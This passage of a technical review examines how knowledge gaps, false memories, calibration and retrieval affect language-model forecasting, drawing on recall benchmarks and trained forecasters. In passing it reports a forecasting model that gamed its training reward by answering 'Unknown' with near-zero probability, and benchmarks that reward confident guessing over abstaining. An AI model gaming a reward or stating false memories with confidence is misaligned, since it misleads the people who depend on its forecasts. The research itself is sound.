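The Grand Prix example shows the difference in numbers. Suppose a model considers Melbourne and Adelaide equally likely to host the race, and the chance that rain disrupts it is 0.6 in Melbourne and 0.3 in Adelaide. The model can average the two and forecast 0.45, which adds (0.45 − 0.6)² = 0.0225 to its expected Brier score. If it instead picks one of the cities at random and treats the guess as a memory, it adds nothing half the time and 0.09 the other half, or 0.045 on average. More generally, let wᵢ be the weight the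 model gives to city i, pᵢ the forecast it would make for that city, m the weighted average of those forecasts, and q the true probability. Then

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q)² = (m − q)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − m)².

The left side is the average error from committing to one city, and (m − q)² is the error from averaging over the cities. The remaining term is never negative, so committing gives a larger error on average unless every city leads to the same forecast.

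This argument assumes that a model without the fact makes a sensible guess. A model that ignored the venue and answered 0.1, because rain rarely disrupts races, would add 0.25 to its expected score, more than the 0.09 added by placing the race in Adelaide.

### Remembering past events

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, supply many past questions with known answers. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, used them to test recall as part of their forecasting benchmark, Prophet Arena. They took 100 events from the market Kalshi that had closed before October 2023, which was before the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. They prompted each model for a probability for each outcome and for whether it recognized the event. If it did, it had to give the remembered outcome and at least two details that could only come from memory,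 and if it didn't, it was told not to invent any details.

Models recalled entertainment events most reliably. They did badly on weather, where a typical question asked for the highest temperature in Miami on August 29, 2023, and on politics, where many questions concerned a president's approval rating on a given day. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to remember events in every category, but almost all their memories of weather and politics were false. Each category has a small sample, so the differences between categories are rough estimates.

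Yang and colleagues also count one answer about a music chart as a failure to recall exact dates, but the model may have made no mistake. Asked which song was number one on the Billboard Hot 100 on July 13, 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" but cited the chart dated July 15 and treated the two dates as equivalent. Billboard publishes each chart several days before the date printed on it, so the July 15 chart was already out on July 13. A real error of a week would matter for a question about how long a song stays at number one.

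### Scoring recall on similar markets

Yang and colleagues left open how much inaccurate memories harm forecasts. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tried to measure this with yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. They collected 1,300 markets that had resolved in 2023 or 2024 and 1,350 open ones due to close in September 2026 or later. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, asking each model every question once without giving it documents or search.

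For the resolved markets, the models received almost the same recall prompt as in Prophet Arena. The Recall Fidelity Score grades each remembered outcome:

- 0 if the outcome is wrong;
- 0.5 if the outcome is right but the supporting details contain a clear factual error;
- 1 if the outcome is right and the details hold up.

Replies that report no memory are not graded. For the rest, Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the details with web search. The scale misses small errors, including the paper's opening example, in which a model remembered that Anna Sawai won an Emmy in 2024 but dated the ceremony September 22 instead of September 15. Haiku is instructed to overlook dates that are wrong by days, so this answer would score 1.

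Bhaskara and colleagues then gave each model a local recall score for every market. This is the model's average score on the ten resolved markets with the most similar wording, excluding any about the same event. For a question about a European Central Bank rate cut, these would probably be earlier questions about interest rates.

Regressions estimate how a model's error on a market changes with its recall of the neighbors. They compare the four models on the same market, so a hard question doesn't count as evidence of poor recall, and they adjust for some models being more accurate overall. One regression separates the kinds of recall. Compared with a model that recalled all ten neighbors partly correctly, a model that recalled all ten wrongly would have a squared error 0.20 higher, or 0.02 per neighbor. A model with no memory of any of the ten would have a squared error 0.07 higher, or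 0.007 per neighbor. Fully correct recalls were no better than partly correct ones.

The gap between 0.20 and 0.07 is about 2.1 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so it is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

### Which markets the regressions use

| What the regression predicts | Markets | Coefficient on recall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the outcome | Resolved | −0.065 | 0.005 |
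| Squared error, by kind of recall | Not stated | +0.20 for wrong, +0.07 for absent | 0.0003 and 0.04 |
| Squared distance from the market price | Open | −0.028 | 0.008 |
| Log loss against the market price | Open | −0.061 | 0.38 |
| Squared distance from the price, without comparing models on the same market | Open | +0.007 | 0.64 |

In four of the five rows, the coefficient is the change in error when the local recall score rises from 0 to 1, so a negative number means better recall goes with smaller errors. Log loss is a scoring rule that penalizes confident misses more heavily than the Brier score does.

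According to the paper's text, the main regression (first row) uses markets from after the knowledge cutoff, but the appendix lists resolved markets. The sample of 4,897 answers equals the number of usable replies to the recall prompt. Those markets closed before January 2025, and the paper puts the models' cutoffs in late 2024 or early 2025. The "forecasts" were therefore the probabilities models gave when asked to recall how an event had turned out. The regression is good evidence that models' memory is uneven across subjects, in that a model that misremembers some rate decisions tends to do badly on others. It is only indirect evidence about events that a model can't have read about.

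Bhaskara and colleagues give no sample size for the regression that separates wrong from absent recalls. They describe the error as a Brier loss, which requires a known outcome, so the regression probably uses the same resolved markets. If it used the open markets, the error would be a distance from the market price. Either way, the researchers did not compare forecasts of events with unknown outcomes to what later happened.

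The open markets did require real forecasts, but they had no outcomes yet, and a market price is an imperfect substitute for an outcome. In Prophet Arena's main test of 1,367 events, the price had an average Brier score of 0.187, while GPT-5, which saw both the price and recent news, scored 0.184. Because prices and the best models are so close in accuracy, it is unclear which is wrong when they disagree. The association with recall was also weaker on open markets, and two of the three versions in the table found no clear association. The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The regressions on open markets cover 5,724 answers about 1,897 markets, but the study describes only 1,350 open markets and 5,038 forecasts about them from the four models.

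Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that their design is observational. A model whose training text covered central banks well would remember old rate decisions better and forecast new ones better, even if it never used the memories. Randomly chosen or dissimilar neighbors did not produce the same association, so recall of similar markets carries some specific information. But that check can't separate the effect of false memories from the effect of thin coverage in the training text.

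The word "confident" also needs qualifying in this study, because a wrong recall means only that the model named an incorrect outcome as remembered. The probabilities attached to wrong recalls were on average closer to 0.5 than those attached to correct ones.

The figures Bhaskara and colleagues report don't clearly support their conclusion that developers should reduce false memories before expanding what models know. The models reported no memory of 21–33% of resolved markets. When they did remember an outcome, their average score was 0.91, so at most about 9% of those memories, or 7% of all markets, were wrong. If the coefficients measured cause and effect, false memories would add at most 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.014 to the average error, and missing memories about 0.066 × 0.28 = 0.018. Each false memory would add more error than a missing one, but missing memories are at least four times as common.

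### Giving a model a false memory

A cleaner way to compare false and missing memories is to plant a false one and keep everything else the same. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) does this with notes in the prompt. In one problem, seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 should cost $46, but an earlier exchange has led the model to a total of $55. The note keeps the wrong total and omits the items. Kwon then tells the model where the error lies but doesn't give the right figure, and the model can't work it out from the note.

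Four of the eight models confidently repeated the wrong total, although they declined to answer when the note was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined either way. But when Kwon required an answer in a fixed format with no way to decline, those models gave the wrong total 72–100% of the time, and never gave it when the note was empty.

The false memories in this experiment were in the prompt rather than the weights, and the tasks did not involve forecasting. Still, because Kwon varied only the note, the results show that a false memory can cause a worse answer than no memory. The fixed format is also similar to that of a forecasting prompt, which normally requires a number.

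A false memory doesn't always affect a forecast. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tested whether a language model's predictions of monthly changes in a consumer-confidence index followed its errors in remembering the index. If the predictions had copied the memories, they would have moved one for one with those errors, giving a coefficient of 1. The estimate was −0.13 (standard error 0.12), which is consistent with no effect. The prompt contained prices, policy settings and headlines from the month, so the model may not have needed its memory much.

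### Do models know what they know?

A model could limit the damage from false memories if it could tell them from true ones. Qian, Wang and colleagues tested whether models can in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), using FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the United States economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve.

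Each fact appears in three tasks:

1. The model chooses the right value from a short list. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
2. The model chooses a value and also states whether it knows the answer or is guessing. One version of the prompt asks it to recall the value and another to predict it.
3. The model predicts the value after an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

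Many of these figures barely change from one month to the next, so a model could often choose correctly by repeating last month's value. Qian and colleagues therefore removed the figures for which this works and measured accuracy on the remaining 1,340 facts. They also gave rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of the months tested. Random guessing scores about 0.27 on this measure, so a score of s suggests that the model knows about (s − 0.27)/0.73 of the facts. The second column of figures below gives this estimate.

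| Model | Right answers | Known, allowing for guessing | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

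GPT-5 seldom states false memories with confidence. When it claims to know something, it is wrong only 5% of the time. It can also correctly answer far more questions than it claims to know the answers to. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right one, $55.51, from a list. Part of this gap may come from the format, since a model can recognize a price in a list that it couldn't produce by itself.

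Llama's fault is more dangerous in a forecaster. It claims to know 48% of the facts and its accuracy is 43%, a gap that Qian and colleagues describe as slight. After allowing for guessing, however, the estimate of what it knows falls to about 22%. It is wrong on 42% of the facts it claims to know. These comparisons are approximate because the claims cover all 2,226 facts, while the accuracy figures cover only the 1,340 harder ones. All six models are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

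Llama's false claims are concentrated on recent years. Its accuracy falls to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it goes on claiming knowledge until early 2023. That seven-quarter gap shrinks by at most one quarter when the researchers change the thresholds for detecting where knowledge ends. GPT-4o's gap is less certain, ranging from one quarter to six. Forecasts usually start from the latest figures, which are the ones Llama is most likely to get wrong.

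A model's claims about its knowledge also depend on the prompt. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed at about 76%. The absence of hedging in an ordinary answer is also only a weak sign that the model is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found that 75% of the wrong answers from five open-weight models contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The study's instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

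### Turning low confidence into "I don't know"

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe a scoring rule that rewards a model for abstaining, or giving no answer, when its probability of being right is too low. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" earns t, a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than t. Most benchmarks give nothing for abstaining, which makes t zero and any guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argue that this teaches models to guess, because developers choose between models by their benchmark scores. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong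 and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose t is 0.75 and a model states a confidence of 0.9 on answers that are right only 70% of the time. It will answer and earn 0.70 points on average, when abstaining would have earned 0.75. The model's confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states 0.6 for every one is perfectly calibrated, but the rule can only make it answer all of them or none.

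Language models' stated confidence is often miscalibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in the four models it tested, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, while a recalibrated confidence computed from the models' token probabilities was off by 3–11 points.

One way to recalibrate a model is to ask it whether its own answer is true or false and let z be the difference between the scores it gives to the two words. The corrected probability is σ(αz + β), where σ is the sigmoid function and α and β are fitted to questions with known answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this for the open model Qwen3-14B with 500 trivia questions. They also trained a separate copy of the model to judge whether an answer was correct.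 On new questions from the same trivia set, the trained judge accepted 31% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The simple correction accepted 20%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a different set of questions, the trained judge did worse than abstaining every time.

Moon (2026) also found, in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, that a calibration can transfer poorly from one set of questions to another. A calibration fitted to general trivia did worse on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, than telling the model that it could abstain. A calibration fitted to trivia may therefore fail on the obscure facts needed to forecast a provincial election.

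Writing the threshold into the prompt works no better, at least for small models. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed that rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Larger models respond somewhat better. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, as Moon reports it, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

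A forecaster has to give a probability even when the model abstains on the underlying fact, and it can weight the memory by the model's confidence instead of discarding it. If c is the confidence in a remembered fact, p₁ the forecast that uses it and p₀ the forecast without it, the combined forecast is c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀. Suppose the model wrongly remembers Adelaide as the host city, which implies a 0.3 chance of disruption, and would forecast 0.5 without that memory. With a confidence of 0.9 in Adelaide, it forecasts 0.32, which adds 0.078 to the expected Brier score when the true probability is 0.6. If its memories of this kind are right only 40% of the time, a calibrated model would have a confidence of 0.4 and forecast 0.42. That adds 0.032, less than half as much, although the memory is still wrong.

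## What retrieval adds and what it cannot supply

A forecasting model that doesn't reliably remember the host city could look it up. Retrieval means finding documents and adding them to the model's prompt before it answers. Developers use it mainly to supply news from after the knowledge cutoff. In 2024, a news-searching system by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues came close to the combined forecast of human forecasters on selected questions. Retrieval can also fill a knowledge gap, but only if the search finds the missing fact, and a model often needs some of the missing knowledge to search well.

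### From a question to a prompt

The common form of retrieval has four steps:

1. A program cuts every article into chunks, which are passages of a fixed length. Chandak and colleagues use 512 tokens, or nearly 400 words.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the program compares it with the vector of every chunk.
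4. The program adds the text of the closest few chunks to the prompt.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c, it is

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the question's vector were (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96, and a chunk at (4, −3) would score 0. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers.

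Cutting articles into chunks can separate a fact from its context. A long report on the Grand Prix may mention Melbourne only in its first paragraph, so a later chunk about a rain delay may not include the city's name.

### Searching for the wrong city

For the question "Will heavy rain disrupt the 2027 Australian Grand Prix?", the closest chunks will probably be about the race, such as the calendar announcement or a report on the wet race of 2025. An outlook for a rainy autumn in southern Victoria might be better evidence, but it may rank far lower because it doesn't mention the race and the question doesn't mention Victoria. The embedding model is also a language model, so it could still match the two if it has learned that the race takes place in Melbourne. If it has the same gap as the forecasting model, the outlook won't reach the prompt.

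A model that writes its own search queries can search more than once, and what it does first depends on what it knows:

- If it knows that the race is in Melbourne, it can search for Melbourne's weather in early April.
- If it knows that it doesn't know the city, it can search for the city and then for the weather there.
- If it wrongly remembers Adelaide, it searches for Adelaide's weather and finds accurate pages about the wrong city. Those pages don't mention the race, so they don't correct the mistake.

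In the last case, retrieval makes the error harder to spot, because the model can support its forecast of 0.3 with real rainfall figures. The model may also ignore a useful page in its prompt. If the page reports storms approaching Melbourne, a model that places the race in Adelaide has no reason to raise its forecast.

This gap is easy to close, because almost any article about the race names Melbourne or Albert Park. One search using the question's wording would probably be enough, if the model runs it and uses the result instead of its false memory. Other gaps require a longer series of searches, and search agents (models that search repeatedly before they answer) often lose track of where they are in the series.

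In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. Frederick Douglass published it, but an agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for it, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The researchers tested a search agent based on GPT-4o-mini with 1,000 questions that need two to four linked facts. It got 551 wrong, and in 382 of those it had not retrieved a passage that the answer required. They then gave the model a running checklist of unanswered sub-questions and left the search engine unchanged. The number of wrong answers with a missing passage fell to 234, so the search engine could already have found many of those passages.

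However, with the checklist, the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533, and the model more often gave up or marked a sub-question as answered before it had enough evidence. Part of this shift comes from the labeling, since only the checklist records such premature decisions. Even so, a model can find a page and still fail to use it correctly.

Stronger models have the same problem. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), five of six agents made 51.6–64.1% of their errors because they never retrieved the evidence. All six used the same embedding model as Chandak and colleagues, and the paper attributes the missed evidence to the agents' queries rather than the search engine. After an agent found its first key document, 57.9–74.0% of its later search rounds added no new evidence.

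### Pages that supply only a name

A page can be essential to a search without containing the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One page doesn't mention a party, but it identifies the governor as Linda Lingle, which gives the agent a name to search for next. Similarly, in the rain question, an article that places the Grand Prix in Melbourne gives the agent a city to search for.

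To measure how common such pages are, the team deleted one document at a time from the searches of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and reran each search from that point. In 35.7% of 23,322 cases, the model did worse on a combined measure after the deletion, even though the document alone hadn't helped a reader answer the question. That share is probably too high, because almost no document helped a reader on its own, so nearly every harmful deletion counted as the loss of a bridge. Deletions also slightly improved the final answers on average, which suggests many of the changes were random.

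The team also found that names concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. The method doesn't exclude names already in the question, which could inflate the difference.

Some search systems ask a language model to expand the query with related terms or a draft answer. This helps less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and it can make the results worse. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, scored search results from 0 to 100 by how high the relevant pages ranked. In a keyword search of web pages, adding a draft answer by Llama 3 8B raised the score by 4.0 points on questions the model could answer and lowered it by 1.1 on questions it couldn't. Rewording the question, which takes less knowledge, didn't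 change the score on the questions it couldn't answer. Both models in the study are old, but any model would worsen a search about the Grand Prix by adding "Adelaide".

*DetouR* (2026) offers a way around the problem by letting an agent follow links between pages as well as write queries. If the next step in a search is Nancy Lincoln's husband, an agent that can only write queries has to work out that he is the person to look for, while a link on her page leads to him. An encyclopedia article on the Australian Grand Prix would also link to Melbourne.

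### OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on OpenForesight, a set of questions they made from about 248,000 news articles from five outlets. For each article, DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions, and Llama 4 Maverick discarded those that the article didn't clearly settle and picked the best of the rest. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so Maverick rewrote them, and a final check removed any that still did. Only 7% of the original 745,000 questions remained. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

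Web search results can reveal the future even when they are limited to old pages. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a search for "January 6th" restricted to 2020, which returns pages unusually concerned with American politics because of the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Chandak and colleagues therefore supplied news from monthly snapshots of about a million articles from 60 outlets, and left out anything published in the month before each question's resolution date. For a race on April 4, the model would get nothing published after March 4. It would have no weather forecast for race day, but the host city and its climate are in older articles.

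The paper reports that retrieval improved accuracy by "9–18%" across models. It does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but other figures suggest points. Before training, OpenForecaster's base model, Qwen3-8B, answered about 36% of 207 validation questions correctly. In another experiment on the same questions, apparently run without retrieval, it scored 19.3%. The difference is about 17 points, whereas a relative gain of 18% would have raised 19.3% only to about 23%.

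The gain levels off at about five chunks, both for Qwen3-8B and for GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. The program ranks chunks by their similarity to the question, so the sixth and seventh probably repeat much of what is in the first five. Those five may still lack useful information. For the Grand Prix, more chunks about the race would add little, while one about Melbourne's autumn weather might add a lot, but a single search on the question's wording is unlikely to find it.

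Chandak and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model answered each question eight times, and training made the higher-scoring answers more probable. The reward was the Brier score (reversed in the paper, so that higher is better) plus one point for a correct answer. With the Brier score alone, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with near-zero probability on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess with low confidence received almost no reward. The number of news chunks in each prompt varied randomly from zero to five, so that the model could handle different amounts of news.

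On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster was right 33% of the time and had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B. Training didn't help with every type of question. On the validation set, accuracy on "where" questions fell from 47.6% to 45.2%, but that is a difference of one answer, since there were 14 such questions, each answered three times.

The training also improved calibration on SimpleQA, which OpenForecaster answered without retrieval. The training questions were about news events, so the model had learned something general about how much to rely on its own answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer with a probability below 0.1 with "I do not know". That would reduce confident false recall, but a well-calibrated model that doesn't know a fact, such as the host city, still needs a document that states it.

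### Three kinds of error

Chandak and colleagues read through OpenForecaster's wrong answers and describe three recurring kinds: articles that lack the needed information, guesses from general knowledge, and choosing a famous name over the right one. They call the first the most common but don't give counts. One example of each shows how different the causes are:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score | Main cause |
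|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will New York City certify its Democratic mayoral primary? | August 15 (0.2) | July 15 | −0.04 | Knowledge gap and poor judgment |
| What name will the new pope take? | Pius (0.1) | Leo XIV | −0.01 | Unknowable outcome |
| Who will Chelsea face in the round of 16 of the Club World Cup? | Bayern Munich (0.4) | Benfica | −0.16 | Unknowable outcome |

The New York articles gave the date of the primary, June 24, but not the certification schedule. The model estimated that certification takes two to six weeks, which gives a range of July 8 to August 5, but then chose a date outside that range. It also wrongly recalled that officials had certified the 2013 primary by July 2, though that primary took place in September. The city's past certification dates are public, and a forecaster who knew them could have come close to July 15. A second search for "New York City primary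 certification" might have found them, but OpenForecaster gets only one set of articles, chosen by their similarity to the question.

No document could have supplied the new pope's name. The model's articles stopped about a month before the election of May 8, 2025. Pope Francis was still alive then and died on April 21, so the articles contained nothing about the conclave. A forecaster who knew the whole history of papal names would still have spread the probability over several of them. The model's probability of 0.1 for Pius, which lost 0.01 points, was closer to a sensible forecast than to an error.

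In the Chelsea example, the model knew that Bayern and Benfica were in the same group and expected the stronger team to win it, so this isn't really a case of confusing two clubs either. Benfica then beat Bayern and finished first. Chandak and colleagues criticize the model for going by the teams' prominence, but the group matches had not been played when it made the forecast. The model made one factual mistake, calling Bayern the defending champions when Manchester City had won the previous tournament. Correcting it would probably have changed the forecast only a little, since Bayern were still the favorites to win the group.

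A question about Harvard University is a better example of a prominent name displacing the right one. It asked who would give Harvard one week to produce records on its exchange visitors, and the background mentioned that the secretary of state issues such orders. The retrieved articles described a similar demand by Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, who had given Harvard 72 hours. Before training, the model answered Noem with a probability of 0.95. Late in training, it correctly answered Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, with a probability of 0.7.

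None of the articles named the secretary of state, so the link between the office and Rubio had to come from the model's weights. The link may have been there from the start, or the model may have learned it from the training questions, which run to April 2025. The model still placed Rubio in the office in 2024, a year too early. Retrieval had supplied a plausible wrong answer, and the model needed the knowledge in its weights to reject it.

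### Small models with summaries and Wikipedia

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), tested whether small models can forecast well if something else supplies the information. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a separate model with web access wrote a short news summary for each of the 512 most-traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. Levy trained three sizes of Qwen to match the market price and tested them on the last 128 questions.

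The score is negative cross-entropy, which for a market price m and a forecast p is

m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p).

Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores −0.69 whatever the price.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained further | | −0.62 |
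| Always 0.5 | | −0.69 |

Before training, all three Qwen models did worse than answering 0.5 every time, so part of their improvement probably came from giving fewer extreme forecasts. After training, they beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and size no longer made a clear difference. Levy concludes that the information in the summaries had come to limit the models' performance.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. Levy ran each model size only twice, and the two runs of the largest model were the best and the worst of the six. The maximum score is also below zero, because even a forecast equal to the market price m scores m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m). For a market at 10%, that is −0.33. The thesis doesn't report the maximum for these markets, so some of the leveling off may come from scores approaching it.

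A further experiment supports Levy's interpretation. With two longer summaries in the prompt, the small trained models improved somewhat, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more. The larger model apparently made better use of the extra information, so size may matter again once the prompt contains enough of it.

The thesis doesn't test whether the models know basic facts such as host cities. A summary written for a question would usually include the facts needed to understand it, so a small model could do well without knowing them. The models also depended on the summaries being accurate. One market asked whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by July 11, 2025. The summary wrongly implied that strikes had already settled the question, and the model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%. Levy reports that all the trained models made errors of this kind.

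In another experiment, the models had to find their own information with a tool that let them read up to five passages of Wikipedia as it stood on the forecast date. A model could check the host city by opening the article on the Australian Grand Prix, but only if it thought to look and chose the right title. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in training on single outcomes, and added in October 2026 that a flaw in the training method had also weakened these results. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Wikipedia can fill knowledge gaps.

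A later blog post apparently by Levy, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, reports better results from letting a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, search for itself during training. It could use old versions of Wikipedia, a news search and archived web pages, all limited to the past. Its Brier score on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus kept improving as training continued, whereas the earlier models had leveled off. The author also changed the tools and the questions along the way, so it is unclear from the post how much of the gain came from searching. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has also trained its prediction model further.

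### When news makes a forecast worse

Accurate documents can also lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each answered once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date. Averaged over the four models, the share of right answers was:

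| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

The news made almost no difference overall. The four models gave 382 right answers out of 600 without it and 373 with it. The figures for single categories are rough because each category had only 25 questions, which all four models answered. The largest drop for one model in one category was DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment, from 17 right answers to 10.

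Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but accuracy is the safer measure because some of those scores can't be correct. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right and had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model says yes only when its probability of yes is above 0.5, a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. When asked to state their confidence, the models seem to have sometimes given the probability of yes and sometimes their confidence in the answer they chose. One published "no" comes with 0.34, which looks like the probability of yes, and another comes with 0.85, which looks like confidence in no.

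News helped much more in Chandak and colleagues' tests, probably because of the type of question. The answers to their questions are names or places, which news articles often contain, so a model that had no idea of the answer can find a good candidate. A yes-or-no question already states the possible outcome, so the model has to judge how likely it is, and a few headlines can distort that judgment. Event counts similarly failed to help models forecast violence in conflict zones.

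The study describes three ways in which news led models astray, with an example of each but no counts:

- Recency bias is giving too much weight to the latest reports. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model without news said no, with a probability of 0.34. After reading about "record highs", it said yes, with 0.54, and was wrong.
- Rumor overweighting is treating speculation as fact. A model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its mind after reading headlines that called a rise likely.
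- Definition drift is a change in what the model takes a term to mean. For "Will MATS applications open in March?", a model without news correctly took MATS to be an academic program that usually opens applications that month. The snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to that meaning and answered no.

The first two errors are misjudgments of how much a report should change a forecast. Common-sense expectations, such as that governments often take longer to act than headlines suggest, would have improved both forecasts. The models seem to have applied such expectations until the news arrived, and nothing in the snippets prompted them to keep doing so.

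The MATS error is closer to the wrong host city error. Karkar and Chopra searched for news using the text of the question, and online the acronym more often means the trucking show. The model had learned the right meaning but stopped using it when the snippets were about the trucking show. If the model had written the query itself, it could have added "academic program" to the acronym, but a model that had never heard of the program could not have done so.

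## Missing knowledge or poor judgement

A model can have the knowledge a forecast requires and still get the forecast wrong, as one did when headlines about a trucking show made it drop the right meaning of MATS. A bad forecast alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacked a fact. A missing fact is to blame only if the forecast needs the fact, the model lacks it, and the model would have forecast well with it. Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold, so each needs its own experiment.

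### Testing the argument

| Premise | Experiment | Grand Prix version |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast needs the fact | Change the fact and nothing else | Tell the model that the race is in Melbourne, then that it is in Adelaide, and compare the forecasts |
| The model lacks the fact | Ask for it in a closed-book test, in several wordings | Ask which city hosts the race |
| With the fact, the model would forecast well | Add the fact to the prompt and nothing else | Add "The race takes place in Melbourne" and see whether forecasts improve over many such questions |

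One experiment can't replace another. A model that forecasts better after reading that the race is in Melbourne may have lacked that fact, or it may have stored the fact but not considered the venue. Only the closed-book test separates these cases. A model can also fail the closed-book test without forecasting any worse, like the model that expects the 2027 race in March but still correctly treats it as an autumn event.

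Adding the fact rarely removes all of the error. In the Grand Prix example, placing the race in Adelaide adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score. Suppose the model is told that the race is in Melbourne but underrates the city's rain and forecasts 0.45 instead of 0.6. The added error falls to 0.0225, so the missing fact caused three quarters of it and poor judgment the rest. But a model that overrates rain everywhere might forecast 0.5 for Adelaide and 0.8 for Melbourne. Learning the right city would then raise its added error from 0.01 to 0.04, because its two mistakes had partly cancelled out.

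### Search before and after the event

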